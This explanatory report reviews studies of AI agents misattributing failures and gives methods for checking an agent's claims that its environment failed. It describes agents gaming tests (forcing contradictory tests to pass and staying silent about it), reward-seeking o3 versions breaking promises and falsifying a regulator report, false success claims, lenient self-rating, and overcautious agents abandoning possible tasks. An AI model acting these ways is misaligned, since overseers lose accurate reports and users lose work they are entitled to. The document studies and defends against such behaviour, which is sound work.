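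Sometimes no workaround exists, and the agent should report that the task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 such tasks from four existing benchmarks. They had three strong models complete the original tasks, then removed the tools that every model had used. Human reviewers examined 283 of the altered tasks and agreed that 94.7% were impossible with the remaining tools.

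The nine models tested had clear instructions to decide first whether each task was possible, and to stop and name what was missing if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. Qwen3.5-9B did worst and continued with 73.9%.

Cheng and colleagues report that models that continued with an "impossible" task sometimes answered it correctly. In 91 of 100 such cases they checked, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because it had seen the benchmark in training. The instructions forbade answering from memory, so these still count as errors in the experiment. However, each model's published number of correct answers equals the number of tasks it continued with, so that number may include failed attempts.

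The error rate fell sharply when one model planned the work and another carried it out. The best pair went ahead with only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. Planning requires a model to list what it will need before it starts, which could make a missing tool easier to spot.

But an agent that refused every task would have an error rate of 0% on this measure. To tell whether an agent recognises impossible tasks, we also need to know how often it gives up on possible ones. Cheng and colleagues don't report this separately. For single agents, they combine both kinds of task into one score, which treats giving up on a possible task the same as attempting it and failing. On the largest of the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the possible tasks, so we know only that it gave up on at most 16.7%.

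There is even less evidence about the pairs, because Cheng and colleagues tested them only on impossible tasks. To calculate a combined score, they assumed that each pair would succeed on possible tasks as often as its second model did alone. A planner that stopped far too readily would therefore still score very well. The 2.6% could reflect better judgement, greater caution or both.

ToolBench-X roughly indicates how often agents give up too soon, since all its tasks were possible. Tian and colleagues classified 26.7% of the failed runs as early abandonment. The models failed about 61% of tasks on average, so early abandonment accounted for roughly 16% of all runs. But the category also includes runs that ended with an invalid answer, and an agent that stops early hasn't necessarily blamed its tools.

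### When the tests contradict the instructions

Coding agents face a similar choice when a test contradicts their instructions. *ImpossibleBench* measures what they do by taking tasks from existing coding benchmarks and changing the tests to create this conflict. For example, a function for finding prime numbers might have to report that 7 isn't prime. Because an agent can't satisfy both the test and the instructions, any pass means it put the test first. It should instead leave the test failing and explain the contradiction.

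GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, which consists of shorter programming problems. The difference suggests that the pass rate depends so much on the setting that a single rate for each model would mean little.

Instructions had a strong effect on the shorter problems. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of one set under looser instructions, but only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test it found. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Agents may need explicit permission to report a flawed test, and even with permission they may not report one on complicated work.

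A low pass rate still doesn't show that an agent reported the flaw, since it may have failed without explaining why. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 forced a pass on 21.7% of contradictory tasks, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 did so on under 3%. The models always disclosed this when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus, which wrote little as they worked, never mentioned it unasked. An agent's silence about a conflict is therefore weak evidence that it failed to notice one.

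### Why false external blame is harder to measure

Cases where agents miss external faults are much better documented than cases where they wrongly blame the environment. Researchers can remove a tool or corrupt its output, so they know that any agent that carries on as normal has missed the fault. They have done this in several experiments with different models, tasks and faults, and agents missed a substantial share of the faults in all of them.

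To measure how often agents wrongly blame their environment, researchers need failures that the agent caused in an environment known to work, along with the agent's explanation of each. Huang and colleagues had many such failures but asked only what the agent had done wrong. Li and colleagues asked about both agent errors and environment faults but published only overall accuracy. Kraishan's runs without a planted fault come closest, but they record whether the agent suspected one result, not how it explained a failure.

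This imbalance in the evidence doesn't show that agents miss faults more often than they invent them, because most of the experiments put a fault in nearly every run. Agents therefore had many chances to miss a fault and few to blame a working tool.

The gap makes it hard to decide how far to trust an agent's complaint. Suppose again that an agent correctly blames half of the external faults, at the base rate of 15.3% for computer-use agents. If it also blames the environment for 2% of its own errors, 82% of its complaints will be right, but if that share rises to 20%, only 31% will be. None of these experiments measures *f* well enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

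## Why would an AI system blame its circumstances?

People may blame circumstances to protect their self-esteem, because they expected to succeed, or to impress an audience. At least six mechanisms could lead an AI agent to blame circumstances too, and none requires self-esteem. These mechanisms can combine, and most can also make an agent miss a real external fault.

### Copying human excuses

Language models first learn by predicting large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. People wrote most of that text, including many accounts of failed projects, exams and products. If the writers tended to blame circumstances, a model that predicts their words well will learn to blame circumstances too. Li and colleagues argue that models inherit biases about causes in this way.

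If they are right, the bias should depend mainly on pretraining rather than on later training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 human biases. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained a version of each on its own usual set of example instructions and answers and another version on the other model's set. They repeated each combination three times. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

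The comparison covered each model's overall profile of biases, so it doesn't show where the self-serving bias comes from. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from. Before instruction training, both models scored close to zero on the three biases that the study measured both before and after it. Pretraining may therefore determine which biases later training brings out. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found stronger biases in models with instruction training.

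Imitation is hard to test as an explanation because it can account for almost any behaviour. When Gemini called itself a disgrace after failing to fix a problem, Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* reported one commenter's guess that Gemini was repeating what frustrated programmers write online. People write both excuses and self-reproach, so imitation predicts excuses only if they are more common than self-reproach in similar situations. Imitation also doesn't fit the foraging experiment by Okada and colleagues very well, because people's bias came mostly from the safer partner, while the agents' bias came mostly from the riskier one.

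### The role in the prompt

A model may have learned both how workers defend themselves and how reviewers criticise them. The role in its prompt could then determine which pattern it follows. If so, changing only the role should change where the model places blame, as Li and colleagues found with their ambiguous records.

They argue that telling a model to be objective typically produces more defensive justifications, and that forcing it to take the opposite view can lead it to blame itself without grounds. When their three models diagnosed failures in both roles, accuracy rose for two and fell slightly for the third.

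Roles explain less about agents in ordinary use, because an agent that does a job and then reports on it has the same role each time, whether or not it makes excuses.

### What the agent can't see

Suppose an agent controls a computer by looking at screenshots. It decides to click "Save", but the click lands slightly too low and nothing happens. The agent knows that it chose the right button and clicked, and it sees that the screen hasn't changed. It would have the same information if the button were broken.

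*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents that operate graphical interfaces fail, describes a grounding error in which the agent's reasoning picks the right target but its action misses. In one version, the agent keeps clicking where it believes the button is while the screen stays the same. *Tactile* (2026) lists other possible causes of a failed step, including an outdated screenshot and an application that doesn't respond. Screenshots usually don't show whether a button is enabled, so the agent often can't tell from them why a click failed.

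An agent can reason correctly from the information it has and still blame the wrong thing. Suppose it misses 5% of its clicks, and 1% of buttons are broken. When a click has no effect, the button is broken about 17% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.0595). But if the agent assumes that it misses only 0.1% of its clicks, it will put that chance at 91%. It makes the same mistake as a test-taker who overestimates their own ability and then blames the test.

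Trying again can strengthen an agent's false belief that a button is broken. If misses were random, three failed clicks in a row would mean a 99% chance that the button was broken. But if the agent miscalculates the button's position the same way every time, three failures are no more informative than one, and the chance is still 17%.

The same lack of information can make an agent mistakenly report success. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark based on Salesforce's business software, describes an agent that tried to click an "Add" button but missed. The agent's history still listed the click, and at the next step the agent wrote "Perfect!" and treated that part of the task as done.

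Limited information may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed bugs for its own misclicks. It may also explain the results of Arslan's supply-chain experiment, where the agents' position in the chain accounted for their apparent company loyalty. Those agents could leave the origin of a problem blank but did so in only 0.2–0.3% of their reports, so a lack of evidence hardly ever stopped them from assigning blame.

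### Leniency toward its own work

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), the study of ten leading models mentioned earlier, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that a model judges the same work differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Limited information can't explain this difference.

They asked models to rate how correct or how risky an action was, usually from 0 to 10, in three situations:

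- **New conversation.** The action appeared in a user's message, with nothing to imply that the model had produced it.
- **Previous message.** The action appeared in the model's own last message, and the user then asked for a rating.
- **Same message.** The model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

The actions included software repairs, code with security flaws, and emails that leaked confidential documents. Some were the model's own, and others came from other models or people.

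GPT-5 rated its software repairs less accurately when the conversation implied that they were its own. In a new conversation, a randomly chosen working repair had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. The chance fell to 92% when the repair was in the previous message and 89% when it was in the same message, mainly because the failed repairs got higher ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in the same formats and stayed at 99%, so the format alone didn't cause the change.

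Some effects were much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when the code appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had apparently leaked the document itself. Such extreme shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. All ten models showed the bias in some tasks, and letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently reduce it.

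Ignorance doesn't explain the models' leniency, because they could recognise the problems in a new conversation. Pride doesn't explain it well either. A person protecting their reputation should care about being named as the author, but when Khullar and colleagues simply told a model in a new conversation that it had written the code, its average rating typically changed by less than half a point. However, the models may not have believed the statement.

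These were lenient ratings, not explanations of failure. Leniency could still lead an agent to wrongly blame its environment, because an agent that thinks its code is correct has more reason to suspect that a failing test is faulty. The conversations were also short, so the effect may differ in long tasks.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a related effect with planted errors. They put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check it. They also presented the same claim as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. In those ten, the most effective label raised the rejection rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected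 the wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it appeared as a memory.

Part of the increase came from separating the claim from the surrounding text, regardless of how the claim was labeled. Each combination included only 30 problems, and the effect was weaker in the two models trained to reason at length.

The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. If an agent corrects its own mistakes without saying so but reports errors from other sources, its report could be misleading even if every statement in it is true, because it would mention only the problems the agent didn't cause.

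### Training that rewards a good report

After pretraining, developers often train a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program, person or other model grades the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader gives more credit for a convincing excuse than for an honest admission, the model will learn to make excuses. If the grader can't tell whether the work is finished, the model may learn to claim success.

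This explanation requires models to adapt to what a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether they do. A model that pursues its grader's approval usually behaves like one that follows its developer's wishes, because graders usually reward what developers want. To make the two conflict, the researchers trained one copy of a model on fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.

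Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of reinforcement learning broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

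The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the earlier version's did. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* considers other explanations, such as the later version having learned the documents better, and finds none adequate.

These versions of o3 had no safety training. In tests of coding style, grader-following grew less on some tasks, or its growth was uncertain. The models also weren't asked to explain a failure. The experiment is good evidence that a grader's preferences can determine whether a model finishes a task dishonestly or admits that it can't. It is plausible, but untested, that those preferences can also make a model choose an excuse over an admission.

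Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could push a model to blame itself too much. Someone who wrote a vague request may give a higher rating to "Sorry, I misunderstood" than to "Your request was ambiguous". A model trained on such ratings would learn to apologise for faults in its instructions, and users would not find out that their requests were unclear.

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 94% of failures with human requests, which fits this explanation. It blamed the instructions more often when they came from another agent, which also fits, since another agent doesn't usually rate its answers. But the model may have been right about many of those requests.

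### Notes that preserve a wrong explanation

Many agents keep notes that they read in later sessions, so a wrong explanation can outlast the failure that prompted it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn by writing notes about a world of blocks and rocks. One agent wrote that the tool for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably, and that it should throw them instead. The claim was false, and when researchers erased every mention of it from a copy of the agent, the copy built significantly taller towers. An agent that believes such a note stops using the tool, so it never discovers that the tool works.

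Notes can also make weak evidence look strong by repeating it, though "repetition is not evidence" (*When Not to Write Memory*, 2026). For example, Gemini's notes about interface errors led it to expect more errors.

Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared ways to correct false claims that two personal agents had saved. Taking a claim back in conversation reduced later failures from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent and from 37.9% to 35.1% for the other. Editing the saved notes reduced them to 30.3% and 31.6%.

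Wrong notes can also lead a model to blame itself mistakenly. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in a model's records, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the dialogue. When the model diagnosed its wrong answers without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the step where it wrote the answer, because the false record seemed to support that answer.

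The AI Village staff found that Gemini still treated misclicks as bugs after it had corrected its notes about an adversary, so those notes can't explain all its complaints.

### Why not just ask the model?

Models are poor at identifying what influenced their answers, so asking a model why it blamed a tool may not reveal the reason. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions, included a user's suggested answer, and required the models to end by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it.

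Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited the user in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case (55% and 77%), was 0.66. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

Training can considerably improve how models report what influenced them. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses and corrected only the final statement about influences, using the results of the repeated questions. After training on these examples, four open models scored between 0.85 and 0.90, up from between 0.49 and 0.80. Training a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning brought the score to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the answer that users see.

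The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of information, and training on user suggestions alone made models worse at acknowledging other kinds of information. The study also examined answers to questions rather than failures at tasks. But if a user's wrong suggestion causes a failure and the agent doesn't mention it, the agent's report leaves out an external fault.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

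To find out why a model blames its environment, researchers could change one possible cause at a time and see whether the blame changes, instead of asking the model. They would need failures with known causes, such as some buttons that are broken and others that the agent misses. They could then count how often the agent wrongly blames the environment and how often it fails to report a real fault there.

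| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied excuses | The share of excuses in the pretraining text | Models that read fewer excuses make fewer |
| Role | Whether the prompt says "worker", "reviewer" or neither | Blame changes with the role |
| Limited information | Add a mark showing where each click landed | False external blame falls |
| Leniency | Move the full record of the work to a user's message in a new conversation | The model finds more of its own errors |
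| Pleasing a grader | Train copies on documents about graders that reward excuses or admissions | Explanations follow the grader's preference |
| Old notes | Erase complaints about tools from a copy's notes | The copy blames the tools less |

Changing the pretraining text would be the most expensive option because it requires training whole models from scratch. Swapping instruction data between existing models, as in the study of OLMo and T5, is cheaper but less direct. The experiment on graders may be easier to adapt, since Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work for other tendencies.

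Showing agents where their clicks land would be an easy first step. If false blame mostly disappears, developers can fix much of the problem without retraining the model. If an agent can see that it missed the button and still reports a bug, limited information isn't the main cause, and leniency or training becomes a more likely explanation.

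## How can a claim that the environment failed be checked?

A developer who reads that a test was broken or a server was down needs to know whether that explains this particular failure. Figures on how often agents are right show only how likely the explanation is to be true. The most direct check is to run the work again with one thing changed.

### Checking a "pre-existing failure"

Suppose an agent adds a discount field to an online shop's order page and then runs the project's tests. One test, which creates an invoice using exchange rates from a server, fails with the message "access denied". The agent reports that this failure is pre-existing and unrelated to its change.

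The developer first makes a fresh copy of the project as it was before the change and runs the same test on the same machine. If the test passes, the agent's claim is probably false. If it fails, the developer should compare the error messages, because a change from "access denied" to "unknown field: discount" would mean the current failure is new.

The copy has to be fresh because earlier runs can leave things behind. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analysed 147 failures of a system in which AI agents write and repair software. One test expected to find exactly one event in a log but found three, because nothing had cleared the log after earlier runs. The code was correct, and rewriting it could not have made the test pass.

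Next, the developer repeats the test on both versions, because a single run can give a misleading result. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside program kept breaking a database about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after making one test entry that happened to succeed before the next break.

If a test fails at random in a share *f* of its runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a test that fails 5% of the time, five runs will reveal the problem only 23% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 59 runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) used 10,000 runs and still doesn't treat that number as a guarantee of finding rare cases. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but a flaky test may keep failing while a server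 is overloaded. According to *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), the rerun feature of Maven, a tool for building Java programs, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures in one study.

Repeated runs can also separately test the agent's claims that the failure is "pre-existing" and that it is "unrelated" to the agent's change. If the test fails in 6 of 20 runs on the untouched code and 7 of 20 on the agent's version, the test was already flaky and the change has had no visible effect. If it fails in 1 of 20 runs on the untouched code and 9 of 20 on the agent's version, "pre-existing" is still true, because the test was flaky before the change. But "unrelated" is probably false, because chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time.

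The third step is to run a known-good solution in the same environment. In this example, that could be last month's release, which passed this test when it came out. If that release now also fails with "access denied", something other than the code has changed. If it passes, correct work can succeed in the environment, but the test may still be too strict.

The developer should also run a version with a deliberate mistake, which the test ought to reject. Shaikh and colleagues deleted two of their system's automatic checks after finding that no deliberate defect could trigger them.

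If the developer then finds that the test machine's password for the exchange-rate server has expired, the last step is to renew it and run both versions again.

| Untouched code | Agent's version | What this shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The expired password caused the failure, and the agent was right | Mistakes that this test doesn't look for |
| Passes | Fails | The agent's version has a problem that the password was hiding | Whether the change is wrong or the test is too strict |
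| Fails | Fails | The password wasn't the only cause, if it was a cause at all | What else is wrong |
| Fails | Passes | The change may have repaired an older fault | Whether the test is flaky |

If an old password caused a failure, putting it back after the repair should make the failure return. Shaikh and colleagues call a diagnosis confirmed only if they removed the repair and reproduced the failure. They also withdrew several diagnoses that later measurements disproved, including one that blamed a component that turned out to be correct.

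A result holds only for the version of the work, the version of the test and the environment that produced it, so Jarmak records all three with each verdict. Without that record, a developer may compare two runs that differ in more than the agent's change.

### When both the agent and the environment were at fault

Simple checks give the wrong answer in the table's second row, where the password has expired. If the developer only undoes the agent's change, the test still fails, so the change seems not to be the cause. If the developer only renews the password, the test also fails, so the expired password seems not to be the cause either. The test passes only if the developer does both.

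In the earlier timeout, by contrast, either a better loop or a faster server was enough to pass, so a developer who tries only one repair seems to have found the whole cause. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to try all four combinations of old or new code with the broken or repaired environment.

Together, the four results show which repairs would work, but not how to divide the blame between the agent and the environment. Whether the agent should have coped with a slow server depends on a standard of competent work, such as the one that benchmark auditors apply.

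If the failure happened partway through a long task, the developer has to rerun the agent, not just a test. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with teams of agents in which one agent instructs the others. A model proposed a cause, then edited the instruction or plan at the suspected step. The run then resumed from that step with everything before it unchanged, three times for each edit. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly changes individual steps and reruns what follows.

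Ma and colleagues counted a proposed cause as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the edit but made little or no further progress. In 234 trials on research tasks, they validated 21% of the proposed causes, partly validated 7% and refuted 20%. The other 53% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. Some of the successes may have been luck, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt without any edit. A careful check would include rerunning the original version as well.

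Some inconclusive trials exposed a real fault in the environment. One agent had to go straight to the bottom of an article, but its browser tool could only scroll a page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added the missing action and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable.

They also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. When they re-examined 29 failures for which earlier researchers had named a single decisive step, they judged that answer uncertain in 14. A report that names one cause may therefore be right even if other answers are also right.

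### Turning a proposed cause into new tests

*ProbeAgent* tests a proposed cause on new tasks instead of replaying the old one. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report. The program identifies what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under which condition, and what would have corrected it. It then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change the setting, such as a database query whose result the agent must save in another format. If the same agent again stops before saving, the explanation gains support.

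Each new task has to be sound, or the test would measure a new environmental fault. *ProbeAgent* requires that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then compares the instructions with the grading. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, 349 drafts failed the first two checks, and the model rejected another 638 that had passed them. In 255 rounds, the model found that the grading imposed a requirement missing from the instructions. The first two checks can miss this fault because a reference solution can meet the unstated requirement.

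The study covered 22 agent configurations, which combined 15 models with seven harnesses, and collected 1,244 failures from 20 of them. In the part of the study that tested for recurrence, the program proposed 239 explanations, and 119 of these reached the sibling tests.

| Result in sibling tasks | Explanations | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 17% |
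| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 22% |
| It recurred in none | 48 | 40% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21% |

An error that recurs with different data, files and tools is unlikely to come from a fault in one environment. If the error doesn't recur, that is much weaker evidence that the task was broken, because the error may instead have been a random slip or depended on a detail that the other tasks lacked.

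*ProbeAgent* also groups similar failures and writes a description of each group's shared error. To test these descriptions, two people each judged 30 failures. They saw each failure once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group, without knowing which was which. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions on average and rejected 83.3% of the similar wrong ones.

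This is good evidence that the descriptions are specific, though 30 failures is a small sample. The people judged whether a description matched the recorded run, not whether correcting the error would have led to success. The program also looks only for mistakes by the agent, so it can't directly test an agent's complaint about a tool. A version that tests such complaints could give the same tool to different agents, or give the same agent a repaired tool.

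### Comparing the report with the trajectory

Rerunning work takes time, and the original environment may no longer exist. A quicker check is to compare the report with the trajectory. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to do this with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. FaithDetector picks out each checkable claim in a report, searches the earlier conversation and tool results for evidence, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error they had found in disputed reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

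Two figures describe how well a method finds unfaithful claims. Precision is the share of the claims it flags that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of all unfaithful claims that it flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. Both scores count equally, so a method can't score well by labeling every claim faithful, even though most claims are.

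| | Precision, unfaithful claims | Recall, unfaithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Simple request | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Most of the gain came from recall, since the simple request missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims and FaithDetector missed about 13%. This may be partly because FaithDetector has to go through the claims one by one, whereas a model asked for "any" unfaithful claims can stop after finding a few.

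These scores don't show how well FaithDetector handles stated causes, because Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for them. They also left out claims that couldn't be settled from the records. In their separate sample of disputed claims, 56 of the 395 couldn't be settled this way.

FaithDetector checks whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. If the trajectory contains the "access denied" message but no run on the untouched code, "pre-existing" is an unsupported claim even though the password had expired. The developer would learn from a flag that the agent hadn't checked, but would still have to run the test. FaithDetector can also require too much evidence. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent never looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

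The trajectory itself may be incomplete. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records that harnesses write with a second log kept outside the harness. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the widely used harness SWE-agent left out some of the model's tool calls. For example, it refused replies that contained several calls at once and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. If an agent truthfully complained that its calls had been refused, a check against this record would find no support for the complaint.

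A second, outside log can expose such gaps. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 66 records and automatically compared them with the outside log. The comparison detected 64 of the changes and flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

### How to ask for the report

Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state which version it concerns, the conditions of each check, the record that supports each claim and what remains unverified. By that standard, a report that names a cause should give the observation behind it and mark anything untested as a guess. The agent in the example could write: "The invoice test fails with 'access denied' on my version and in 20 of 20 runs on the untouched code. I suspect an expired password but haven't tested this." The developer can then check the password without repeating the test runs.

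Such rules could make agents too cautious. An agent that marks every cause as a guess, or mentions none, avoids false accusations but doesn't help anyone repair a broken tool. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too hedged. The work would earn the same credit each time, but only the accurate report would score well. Nobody has yet tested whether their recommendations improve the decisions of people who read the reports.

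Writing down the expected result before a check also helps. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to predict the result of each command before running it, and the share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69%. Even a wrong prediction is useful, because it stops the agent from fitting its explanation to whatever result it gets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it took both failed and successful searches as signs of an adversary.

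A reader who did not do the work should judge the stated causes, since models rate their own work leniently. In the study by Dai and colleagues, three models that read only the record of a run and its before-and-after evidence named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of cases. With only the final code, they named it in 17% or less. But all three overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words. The instructions should therefore require the reader to cite a tool's output for each cause, not the agent's description of it. An outside reader can also blame the agent too quickly, which is a reason to have it argue both sides, as Li and colleagues trained a model to do.

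### Which mistake costs more?

Accepting a false excuse can let a bug through. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. When programs that predict which tests are flaky flagged a test, they were right 99.2% of the time. But developers who dismissed every failure the programs called flaky would have missed about 76.2% of the new faults that the tests had caught.

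Both figures can be true because flaky failures vastly outnumber real ones and more than a third of the new faults showed up in tests that were flaky at other times. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should ask whether a particular failure is flaky, not whether the test is. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites research on Firefox in which users reported far more crashes when developers ignored failures of flaky tests.

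Dismissing a true claim that the environment failed wastes work and can damage code that was fine. Shaikh and colleagues recorded twelve incidents in which their system's own checks blocked correct work. In the most wasteful one, an agent spent 107 turns without getting any change accepted. In another, the system reported a fault in five components when only two had it, and the agents responsible for the other three broke working code while trying to repair it.

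How sure a developer should be before accepting an excuse depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If accepting a false excuse does harm *A* and dismissing a true one does harm *D*, accepting does less harm on average only if the probability that the excuse is true exceeds *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*). Suppose a bug that reaches customers wastes ten hours of work, and a needless rewrite wastes two. The developer should then accept an unchecked excuse only if it is more than 83% likely to be true.

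Suppose a developer loses 10 hours by accepting an agent's wrong complaint about the environment and 2 hours by dismissing a correct one. If 82% of the agent's complaints are right, the developer loses 1.8 hours on average by accepting them (0.18 × 10) and 1.64 hours by dismissing them (0.82 × 2), so dismissing them is slightly better. If only 31% are right, the averages are 6.9 hours and 0.62. Running the test on the untouched code might take 15 minutes, so if it settles the question, checking takes less time than either choice loses in both cases. A server outage that has already ended can't be checked this way, so the developer has to rely on the server's logs or the agent's past record.
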